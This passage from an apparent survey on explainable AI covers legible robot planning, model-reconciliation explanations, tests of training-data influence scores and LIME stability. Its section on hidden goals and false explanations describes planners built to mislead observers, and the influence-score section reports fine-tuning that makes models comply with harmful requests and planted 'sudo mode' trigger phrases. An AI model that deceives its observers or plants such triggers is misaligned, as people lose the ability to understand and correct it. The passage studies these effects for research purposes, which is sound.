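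If we apply this weighting after each step on the grid, moving left first scores 0.88 and moving left last scores 0.5. Moving left first also makes the rest of the plan easier to predict, because it leaves only one optimal path to A, while moving up first leaves three.

In open space, a more legible path is usually longer, because only the straight line is shortest. With A and B at the same coordinates as before and distance travelled as the quantity to minimise, A has a probability of 0.63 when a hand moving straight towards it is halfway there, at a height of 1.5. A path that bends out through (−1,1.5) is 4% longer and raises the probability at that height to 0.73.

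The formula also rewards absurd detours. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares them, and only the current position matters. A hand that swings ten units to the left before coming back travels six times as far as necessary, yet when it is farthest left, goal A has a probability of 0.88, more than with the modest bend. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore add a "trust region", an upper limit on the motion's cost. They found that people became less confident about the goal when motion exceeded this limit.

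### Legible plans from standard planners

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extend the idea from hand movements to lists of actions. (The paper cites nothing later than 2020, so the work is probably older than its date.) Their method needs no special planner. It uses existing programs that read problems written in PDDL, a standard language for describing actions and goals, and it has four steps:

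1. Generate many different plans for the true goal, up to 200 in their tests.
2. Take each opening part of each plan and consider every goal the observer might have in mind. Compute the cost of the cheapest plan for that goal, and divide it by the cost of the cheapest plan that also contains the actions seen so far. Call the ratio $R$.
3. Give each goal a weight proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where a small $\tau$ makes the observer more decisive.
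4. Score how close these weights come to certainty about the true goal, average over all opening parts, subtract $\gamma$ times the plan's cost, and choose the plan with the highest result.

After a step left on the grid, $R$ is 4/4 = 1 for A and 4/6 = 0.67 for B. With $\tau=1$, the probability of A is only 0.58, and $\tau$ would have to be 1/6 to give the earlier 0.88. A ratio also makes the same detour count for less in a longer plan. If both goals were 40 steps away and the first step added two steps to the route to B, the probability of A would be 0.51 with $\tau=1$, while the formula based on extra cost would still give 0.88.

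The program uses the observer's model to score legibility and the robot's model to score cost. In one example, a commander outside a damaged building follows a robot on a map that doesn't show the obstacles inside. The robot drives over some of these obstacles to stay away from the other rooms, which makes its destination more obvious on the commander's map.

Persiani and Hellström tested their method on nine standard types of planning problem, with four possible goals each. With no penalty on plan cost and an observer who saw every action, the chosen plans for stacking blocks were 2.4 times as legible as the optimal plans, but about six times as long, because repeating loops kept raising the score. With $\gamma=0.1$, plans were on average no longer than the optimal ones and only 1 or 2% more legible. In one type of problem, about detecting intruders, the method found no plan more legible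 than the optimal one when the observer saw every action. The trade-off between legibility and plan cost therefore depends heavily on the task. The legibility figures come from the same observer model used to choose the plans, so they don't show that a person would recognise the goal any sooner.

### The smallest sufficient correction

If the office worker already knows the goal but wrongly thinks the robot can open doors, a legible plan won't help him. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* proposes that the robot keep its optimal plan and correct his model instead. In the paper's example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know these requirements expects Fetch to pick up the block and drive off,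 so the tuck looks like a wasted action.

The user's model differs from the robot's in three places. He doesn't know that driving requires a tucked arm, that driving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking lowers the torso. The robot could tell him all three, but the first is enough. Once he knows that driving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan is the best one in his model too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* calls the shortest such set of corrections a minimally complete explanation:

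$$\mathcal{E}^*=\arg\min_{\mathcal{E}}\,|\mathcal{E}|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi,\,M_H+\mathcal{E})=C^*_{M_H+\mathcal{E}}$$

Here $M_H+\mathcal{E}$ is the observer's model after the corrections $\mathcal{E}$, and $C^*$ is the lowest cost of any plan in that corrected model.

The shortest explanation may stop working when the user learns more. If he later finds out that driving requires a lowered torso but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, a plan he had accepted now looks impossible. The robot can prevent this by also telling him what tucking does. With these two corrections, the plan stays optimal whatever he learns about the remaining difference, a property called monotonicity.

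Correcting only the observer's beliefs about the actions in the plan would fail for the delivery robot, because the office worker is wrong about the door, and the robot's route through the long corridor doesn't include opening it. The algorithm therefore searches through models. It starts from the observer's model, makes one correction at a time towards the robot's model, and checks after each whether the plan has become optimal. It considers smaller sets of corrections first. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible sets, and each check requires solving a planning problem.

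A robot can explain less when the person asks a specific question. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish "Why this plan?" from "Why not that other plan?" in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*. To answer the second question, the robot only has to show that its plan is better than the one the person named. If two shorter corridors are blocked and the office worker asks about one of them, the robot doesn't have to mention the other.

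Like most work on explicable plans, the method assumes that the robot knows $M_H$ and that the person plans perfectly. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that people who need an assistive robot can't be expected to spell out everything they believe about it. It uses a language model to estimate how the user's model of the robot differs from the robot's actual model, based on the user's question and the robot's records. This avoids writing down $M_H$, but the explanation then depends on the language model's guess. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that if an explanation doesn't satisfy the person, the robot should conclude that it has misjudged that person's model and ask for more information.

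*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. It notes that for systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change, no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case. Optimality seems unnecessary for the office worker, who would probably be satisfied to hear that the short corridor is impassable, without proof that no better route exists.

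### Acting as expected or explaining

A robot can also explain part of its plan and otherwise do what people expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner choose the plan and the explanation together by minimising

$$|\mathcal{E}|+\alpha\,\big(C_R(\pi)-C_R^*\big)$$

The first term is the number of corrections, and the second is how much worse the chosen plan is than the robot's own best plan. The chosen plan must be optimal in the observer's corrected model.

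Suppose the robot's best plan has a cost of 5 and the plan people expect has a cost of 8. With $\alpha=1$, acting as expected has a penalty of 3, so explaining the best plan is better if it takes fewer than three corrections. If it takes four, acting as expected is better. But a single correction might make a third plan, with a cost of 6, look optimal to the observer. That option's total is 2, with 1 for the correction and 1 for the plan's extra cost, which is lower than both alternatives. Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot whose new software allows complex manoeuvres that could alarm its user. The robot could explain a few of them and do everything else the old way for now.

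If $\alpha$ is large enough, the planner always chooses an optimal plan for the robot. If several plans are optimal, it picks the one with the shortest explanation. The earlier method chose the plan first and then had to explain it. A rover on Mars with little bandwidth would need a low $\alpha$, so that it mostly acts as expected and sends little explanation.

The formula counts every correction equally, however hard it is to understand. It also covers only one trip. If the robot makes the same trip ten times, acting as expected adds 30 units to the total plan cost, but a person with a reasonable memory needs the explanation only once. A planner that optimizes for a single trip would therefore explain too little.

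### Bayesian accounts of the observer

These methods make incompatible assumptions about the observer. Work on legibility assumes that the observer considers several possible goals, including the true one. Work on explicable plans usually assumes that the observer has a single model of the robot, which may be wrong. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes one observer who holds several models of the robot, including a catch-all model that treats every behaviour as equally likely.

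All three measures are then probabilities given what he has seen so far:

- Explicability is the probability that the catch-all model is false.
- Legibility is the probability he gives to the true goal, or to the true value of some other part of the robot's model.
- Predictability is the probability he gives to what the robot will in fact do next.

The older definitions are special cases. If the observer has one ordinary model besides the catch-all and judges only complete plans, explicability depends on how much the plan's cost exceeds the lowest cost in that model. If the catch-all starts with zero probability, we get the legibility of Dragan and colleagues, including its tendency to favor detours.

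With the catch-all included, a detour stops helping once it gets too long. In the table, a hand moves straight from the start to an outermost point at height 1.5, then straight to A. Each goal gets a weight of $e^{-\text{extra length}}$, and the catch-all gets 0.01 whatever path the hand takes. This simplifies the published model but keeps its main feature.

| Horizontal position at height 1.5 | Path length | P(A), two goals only | P(A), with catch-all | P(catch-all) |
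|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (straight line) | 3.2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 3.3 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 4.3 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| −4 | 7.6 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| −10 | 19.2 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With only two goals, a wider swing always helps. With the catch-all, the best path swings out to about −2, and beyond that the observer increasingly suspects he has misunderstood the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, supports this with a small experiment in which 27 of 30 people who saw a very roundabout path named neither of the two intended goals.

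A robot's next moves can be predictable even when nobody understands what it has been doing. For example, a robot that can't revisit a square may wander until only one route is left. The account also implies that a plan's explicability depends on which other plans were available. The same detour is more surprising in a building with many short routes, because the robot has passed up more good options.

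An observer who knows that the robot is trying to communicate may forgive an odd movement. But he then has to reason about what the robot believes about him, and the model doesn't include that reasoning.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) gives a different unified account. The robot holds two copies of the same probabilistic model, one for itself and one for the observer, and measures how far they diverge. Comparing the goals in the two copies gives legibility, and comparing the plans gives predictability. The approach also works for policies learned by trial and error. Persiani and Hellström trained policies to cross tunnels on flooring of a particular colour, then added a reward for making the preferred colour obvious. Raising the weight on this reward from 0 to 5 increased the legibility score from 0.30 to 0.51 but reduced the share of crossings without a collision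 from 99% to 87%.

A robot can use the same measure to choose what to say first. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) treats the best statement as the one that most raises the probability of the robot's actual plan in the observer's model of the robot. "I will grab a red circle" is usually more informative than "I will navigate to the central corridor", because many plans go through the corridor. Suppose the observer considers four plans equally likely. If only the true plan includes the red circle, the first statement raises its probability from 25% to 100%. If all four plans go through the corridor, the second statement leaves it at 25%.

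### Hidden goals and false explanations

A robot that can compute what an observer will infer can also lead the observer to a false conclusion. On the grid, a robot going to A could start with a step to the right. The observer would then assign B a probability of 0.88, and the robot's path would be two steps longer. Hiding the goal is even easier, because the robot can go up three times before turning left without adding any steps. Sreedharan and colleagues define deception as lowering the probability the observer assigns to the robot's true model, and obfuscation as keeping the observer's beliefs spread over many models. In both cases, the planner keeps the same model of the observer and changes only its objective.

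Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) extends her account of legibility to deception. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the 2013 formulation to plan legible or illegible motion when several observers are watching.

An explicable plan can mislead, as when the delivery robot waits at the closed door and leaves the office worker's false belief in place. Sreedharan and colleagues say one could call this a white lie, since its only aim is to make the interaction easier. They call a milder version a lie by omission, in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one that best fits the worker's expectations.

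Explanations raise the problem more directly. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* allows only corrections that agree with the robot's own model, and notes that without this rule the planner could give explanations that contradict that model. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a rescue in which rubble blocks the direct route at several places. To justify the detour truthfully, the rescuer has to mention every blockage, but falsely saying that a particular door is blocked would be enough to explain it. A planner that minimises the number of corrections would select the false statement if the rules allowed it, even without any intention to deceive.

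Requiring true statements is therefore necessary but not enough. The robot's own model may be wrong, and then explanations that match it will be false. A short true explanation can also rely on the listener's errors. Fetch's user accepts the plan after one correction partly because he doesn't know that driving requires a lowered torso. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in their book that one could call minimal explanations lies by omission for this reason. Monotonic explanations reduce the risk, since nothing the listener later learns about the remaining differences can overturn them, but they are longer. They also don't protect against a designer who drops the rule about true statements. The office worker could discover a false claim about a door by trying it, but a false claim about the robot's goal or costs would be much harder for him to check.

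## Retraining experiments that test influence scores

A bank can check an influence score by retraining its model without the loans in question and seeing how the applicant's result changes. Researchers who run such tests use the scores to predict how the model's output will change, retrain on the altered data, and compare the prediction with the actual change. They differ in which examples they remove, how they retrain and what they count as success, and these differences explain much of the disagreement in their results.

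### The linear datamodelling score

Removing one loan at a time makes a poor test, because random seeds can hide so small an effect. Many researchers therefore remove a large share of the examples at once. Their usual measure, the linear datamodelling score (LDS), comes from the *TRAK* paper. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
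2. Train a new model on each subset $S_m$ and record its output $y_m$ for one query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{y_m\}_{m=1}^{M},\;\Big\{\sum_{z\in S_m}\tau(z)\Big\}_{m=1}^{M}\Big)$$

Here $\tau(z)$ is the score of example $z$ for this query, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists. A value of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

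With the three numbers 2, 4 and 9 and a test value of 3, leaving out one number at a time gives three subsets. The influence formula predicts a test loss of −0.67 without the 9, 2.67 without the 4 and 4 without the 2. The real losses are 0, 3.13 and 6.13. All three predictions are wrong, and the first is impossible because this loss can't be negative, but the LDS is still a perfect 1 because their order is right. A high LDS therefore supports the claim that some loans mattered more than others, but it is little evidence of how far the applicant's result would have moved without them.

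Retraining noise lowers the LDS. If the subset and the random seed each move the applicant's result by the same typical amount, even a method that predicted the subset's effect perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Averaging five models per subset cuts the noise variance to a fifth and raises this ceiling to 0.91. If the seed typically moves the result three times as much as the subset does, the ceilings are 0.32 with one model and 0.60 with five. A low LDS can therefore mean that the method is bad or that the researchers trained too few models.

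*LoRIF* used 100 subsets and trained five models on each, for a total of 500 training runs. This was feasible because the model was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 233,000 short passages. EK-FAC had the highest LDS, 0.39. Methods that compress the gradients reached 0.31 to 0.34 at their best, the plain inner product of gradients reached 0.06, and similarity of internal representations reached 0.01. So correcting for curvature helped a great deal on this model, but even the best method ranked the subsets only roughly.

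For larger models, the same researchers use the tail-patch score, which takes less compute. They take the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the original answer rises. On the small GPT-2, this score closely tracked the LDS for the gradient methods, but not for representation similarity. The test probably favours gradient methods because a gradient approximates the effect of one more training step.

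### Early tests on small networks

In 2017, Koh and Liang compared the changes in loss predicted by their formula with the actual changes after retraining. The two matched more closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits than for a small neural network.

They also tested whether the scores could help correct mislabelled data. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of spam and legitimate emails, then simulated a person checking the emails in order and correcting the wrong labels. They ordered the emails by each one's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled email contradicts the others, so the model fits it mainly because it is in the training data, and removing it would raise its own loss sharply. Checking in this order restored the classifier's accuracy sooner than checking at random or starting with the emails the model fitted worst. The test may have gone well because it has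 a known answer and doesn't require an accurate estimate for any single deletion.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. The scores matched retraining results fairly well in shallow networks but were often wrong in deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, on whether training penalised large parameters, and on which test case the researchers picked. Bae and colleagues later found that much of this kind of disagreement arises because retraining from scratch measures something different from what the formula estimates.

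### Following the training run

Differentiating through the training run may predict the results of retraining more accurately. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report that their predictions match the effect of changing the training data almost exactly by the standard measures. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the derivative behind these predictions a metagradient and estimates that computing one takes about as much computation as the training itself. Each metagradient contains one number for every training example, so we can predict the effect of removing any group of examples by adding up their numbers.

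A metagradient is computed for one training run, with its own starting parameters and order of examples. It predicts what would happen if the bank repeated that run without some of the loans, so it avoids the noise from changing seeds. This may be the right prediction for the applicant, since one particular model refused her. But the bank would have to be able to reproduce the run, and each applicant would require roughly as much computation as another training run.

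Less exact versions of the idea can go badly wrong. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that follow the training run step by step but assume plain gradient descent. Modern models nearly always use AdamW instead. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW's real updates. To test both versions, they left one example out of a single training step, let the rest of the run proceed as before, and measured the change in loss at the end. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried. (The learning rate is the step size.)

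| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

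Following the right optimizer helps everywhere, but the learning rate often matters more. The method assumes that each step has a linear effect, which is a good approximation only for small steps. The errors also accumulate, so examples seen early in training get the least reliable scores. Few engineers would lower the learning rate a hundredfold to get a better explanation, because they choose it to get a good model.

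Rounding and the order in which graphics processors do calculations add noise even when everything else stays fixed, but Deng and colleagues found that this noise was small. They also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors, so a tracing program could at least use them to warn users which scores to distrust.

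These correlations are far below what Ilyas and Engstrom report, but the tests are not directly comparable. Leaving one example out of one step has a tiny effect, which is harder to rank than the effect of removing a large group. The method that Deng and colleagues started from also approximates the curvature at every step.

### Known culprits in fine-tuning data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence scores on Llama 2 and Mistral, two language models with 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned the models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller data set, instead of removing examples one by one. They composed that data set so that they knew beforehand which examples should matter.

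In the first task, 20 training examples contained a harmful request with a harmful answer, and the rest were harmless. Fine-tuning on such a mixture raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 complied with from 0.24% to about 90%. For each harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, a tracing method should rank one of the 20 harmful examples first. When half of the data was harmful, three influence methods did so in 93 to 95% of cases for Llama 2. When only 8% was harmful, they did so in 0 to 7% of cases for Llama 2 and 10 to 21% for Mistral. Ranking examples by similarity of internal representations succeeded in at least 96% of cases at every mixture. At 8%, however, its top 20 contained only about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and a sixth for Mistral.

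Results on the other tasks were mostly similar. One data set had ten kinds of sentence transformation, so guessing would find an example of the right kind about 10% of the time. For Llama 2, the influence methods ranked an example of the right kind first in 14 to 39% of cases, while representation similarity did so every time. On arithmetic problems, every method scored at least 94%. In the last task, the researchers planted trigger phrases, such as "sudo mode", that made the model misbehave. The influence methods found an example with the right phrase in 72 to 82% of cases when there was one phrase, but in only 16 to 43% when there were five.

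One of the three reasons Li and colleagues give for the poor results is the approximation of the curvature. In a large model most directions are nearly flat, so the damping term dominates and the inverse Hessian becomes almost a multiple of the identity matrix. This fits their finding that methods with and without the Hessian often gave nearly the same results. Another reason is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the scores fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint.

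They consider the third reason the most fundamental. Influence functions start from changes in the parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. They report that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, by 0.13 units, though only the harmful data changed its behaviour. This argument is weak because the influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. By their figures, the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 units apart, so they had moved almost at right angles to each other.

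A more serious limitation is that the researchers assumed which examples were influential instead of measuring their influence. An example of the same kind as the query is a plausible cause of the model's answer, but a model may also learn what a harmful request is from the contrast with harmless ones. The researchers also fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method picked. For classifying emotions and transforming sentences, the examples picked by representation similarity produced the better models. So similarity is good at selecting useful training data, which is some evidence that the selected examples matter, but this doesn't show that those examples caused a particular answer.

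### Grammar and facts in models trained from scratch

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish which sentences a model had learned something from. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good tracing method should rank those sentences high.

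They studied four grammatical patterns:

- sentences with "there" and a quantity ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself")
- the word order of questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore").

A program that analyses grammar found the sentences to remove. The researchers also studied facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, they removed the sentences that mention both names. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two.

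Removing relevant sentences from the training text lowered the model's scores more for grammar than for facts. When trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the full model chose the correct sentence in 86% of the pairs that test words like "anymore". Without the relevant sentences this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers tested only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the training text. On the main collection of text, the full model got 18.8% of these 601 facts right, and removing the supporting sentences lowered the figure by only 3.7 points. Some answers improved. With the sentences about Warsaw gone, the model stopped giving Warsaw as the capital of other countries and could name Prague for the Czech Republic.

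For the tracing test, they kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They scored a sample of 5 million sentences, plus the relevant sentences for facts, and ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the wrong version. They ran three influence methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity.

They also ran BM25, the standard formula for keyword search. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query, counts rare words more heavily and adjusts for length. It doesn't use the model, so an influence method that can't beat it on a task adds little for that task. The table shows how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property, using the models trained on the most text.

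| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order of questions | at most 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | at most 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main collection | at most 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | at most 26% | lower |

Keyword search scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns because the correct and wrong sentences differ only in a word such as "himself". The search therefore returns sentences that contain "himself", and nearly all of those have the pattern by definition. On facts, subtracting the wrong sentence from the correct one hurts keyword search. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the word "France", so a sentence about France alone ranks nearly as high as one about both Paris and France. Keyword search did much better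 on facts when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence only.

Leaving out the wrong sentence made the influence methods only slightly worse on facts, questions and "there" sentences, but they needed it for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore". This matters in practice because someone tracing an answer often doesn't know what the right or wrong alternative would have been.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the query in some way. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun but could still help a model with "The boy hurt himself". Similarly, a sentence with a negation but no "anymore" could help with the pattern that combines the two. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some expressed the relation for a different pair of names, or contained a phrase like "capital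 of" with neither name.

About 22% of these top-ranked sentences had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their scoring method, which scales every gradient to the same length and so gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

The 35% for facts is therefore not an accuracy rate, because a sentence that mentions only Paris may well have made the model more likely to answer "Paris". Testing this would require deleting the top-ranked sentences and retraining, but the researchers removed only the sentences chosen by their filters. They also used only one random seed and one type of model. Still, a person who reads the top ten sentences to find out where the model learned a fact will mostly find ones that don't state it.

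K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Correcting for curvature also helped in the LDS results on GPT-2.

### Deleting, doubling and rewriting examples

Engineers often care less about a single answer than about a general tendency, such as giving malicious advice. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested whether tracing can find the data behind such a tendency. They used data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow field makes a model behave badly in other fields too. Half of each data set was harmless, and the other half was bad medical advice, insecure code, offensive opinions or faulty arithmetic. The researchers scored the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, fine-tuned again, and had another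 language model rate how "evil" the resulting model was on a 100-point scale.

The paper's method replaces the loss on a test answer with a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to "evil". Removing the examples that scored highest under either this method or ordinary influence functions lowered the model's "evil" rating in every setting, though the new method worked better. Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20% of examples could make the model more "evil" than fine-tuning on all of them. With insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10.

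A score that only measures how strongly an example activates the "evil" direction was 20 times faster and often about as good. It sometimes failed completely with the faulty arithmetic, which has no obvious connection with evil.

These successes are consistent with the failures that Li and colleagues found, because half of the data here was bad, and influence methods also did well at that proportion in Li and colleagues' tests. Removing a large group can also work even when many individual examples are misjudged. Kowal and colleagues tried a harder case with real conversations, of which 2 to 3% were toxic. Fine-tuning on all of them raised the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% ranked safest by the low-compute score gave a rating of 0.8 and the same ability to follow instructions. However, all these ratings are close to the bottom of the scale.

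Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got worse results with deletion. They tried to change how often a model declines to answer questions with no known answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% predicted to most discourage it. They then deleted these examples or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were small, inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Larger or smaller changes to the examples' weights didn't help.

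Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The researchers kept each question and replaced the response with either a refusal or an answer. As intended, the models then declined more often in the first case and less often in the second, and the change was larger than when the researchers rewrote randomly chosen examples.

Another experiment tested how often a model refused harmful requests. On one benchmark, the unmodified model had a safety score of 0.79, and deleting or doubling examples left the score between 0.76 and 0.79. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples to encourage refusal raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for random examples. However, the model also refused more harmless requests. When the examples were rewritten to discourage refusal, the choice of examples made little difference. The score fell to 0.33 with the supposedly helpful examples and 0.35 with random ones.

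An influence score predicts the effect of a small change in an example's weight, and that prediction failed in these models. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that success with rewriting doesn't validate that prediction, because a new answer moves the parameters in a different direction. The rewriting results do show that the scores can find places where new training data has a large effect. A bank could similarly use the scores to decide which loan records to check first, without claiming that deleting any of them would have changed a refusal.

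### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, internal representations, separate text-embedding models and shared words. Rankings of the training data agreed moderately within a family, but agreement between families was low and varied by task, though little by model.

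The experiment involved no retraining, so we can't tell from it which family is right. But if two methods rank the same data very differently, they can't both be estimating the same effect well.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different families do similarly well in applications because they agree on which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. But moderate agreement on pairs and a low correlation between rankings can be the same result expressed in two ways. If two rankings agree on 60% of all pairs, their Kendall correlation, a common measure, is 0.2.

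Model size also plays a part, but the evidence doesn't isolate it. Researchers can retrain a 124-million-parameter model 500 times, but at 7 billion parameters they usually test influence scores against groups of examples they planted or labelled. Larger models are therefore tested differently, and with cruder influence methods. Li and colleagues, for instance, trained only a small set of added parameters and didn't try EK-FAC. When Sindlinger and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training text together, the results changed only modestly for three of the four grammatical patterns. For reflexive pronouns, the models trained on less text gave clearly better results.

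Fine-tuning and training from scratch pose different problems for tracing. In fine-tuning, a few dozen examples can change a model's behaviour, as the 20 harmful ones did, so there are specific examples to find. But whether the model declines a question may depend mostly on earlier training, which the tracing method doesn't cover. When a model learns grammar from scratch, thousands of sentences teach the same pattern. Each has only a little influence, so small errors in the scores can change which ten rank highest.

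The definition of success makes the largest difference. Representation similarity came first in nearly all the tests that Li and colleagues ran and last in the LDS test on GPT-2. It is good at finding texts that resemble the query, which is what people need when they suspect that the data contains harmful examples. The LDS depends on the combined effect of all the examples, most of which look nothing like the query. A loan applicant is asking about that kind of effect when she asks whether she would have been approved without certain records. If the bank's model is small, the best way to answer her is still to remove those records, retrain with several random seeds, and see how often the new models approve her.

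## Experiments that test local surrogates against known answers

Testing a local surrogate requires no retraining, because the bank can query its model as often as it likes, but it is hard to know what the right explanation would have been. Researchers repeat an explanation with new random samples, explain a model whose rule they already know, delete the features that the explanation marked as important, or compare several methods on the same prediction. Only the test with a known rule gives them a right answer to check against, so the other tests provide indirect evidence.

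### Repeating the explanation

LIME alters its inputs at random, so two runs on the same loan application can give different feature weights. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most common criticism of the method. Researchers usually measure it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with two features in common have an index of 2/8, or 0.25, and identical lists have an index of 1.

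Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a model of 500 decision trees to recognise malignant breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 samples per run, and only three features appeared in the top five every time. Over 20 runs, the average index of overlap between runs was 0.59 for the top five features and 0.61 for the top feature. The top two features were always the same pair, but their order varied.

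LIME did much worse on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 hospital measurements over 24 hours. LIME treats each measurement in each hour as a separate feature, for a total of 600. The index for the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Some of this instability may be harmless. If one run picks a patient's latest temperature and another picks the temperature an hour earlier, the index counts them as different features, though a doctor would probably draw the same conclusion from both.

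More samples help, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. Zhou and colleagues' method, also called S-LIME, adds features to the explanation one at a time and tests whether new samples would probably lead to the same choice. If a feature leads the runner-up by 0.5 standard errors and the test requires 1.645, the program needs about $(1.645/0.5)^2 \approx 11$ times as many samples. With a limit of 10,000 samples, the index for the breast cancer case rose to 0.85 for the top five features and to 1 for shorter lists. With a limit of 100,000, the index for the sepsis patients reached 1 and 0.78. If two features matter equally, no number of samples will settle which comes first. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that limiting the number of model calls to save time makes repeated explanations less consistent.

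The kernel width, which sets how quickly a sample loses weight as it gets farther from the input, also affects stability. For images, *GLIME* reports an index of only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples at the default width of 0.25. Suppose an image has 20 patches. A sample that lacks just one patch gets a weight of $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth, and a typical sample, which lacks ten, gets practically none. A run with 2,000 samples has only a 4% chance of including a sample that lacks just one. The surrogate then has almost nothing to fit, and the software's penalty on large coefficients pushes them all towards zero. When the program drew its samples close to the image from the start, 200 to 400 were enough for stable explanations. Widening the kernel also makes LIME more stable, but makes the explanation less local.

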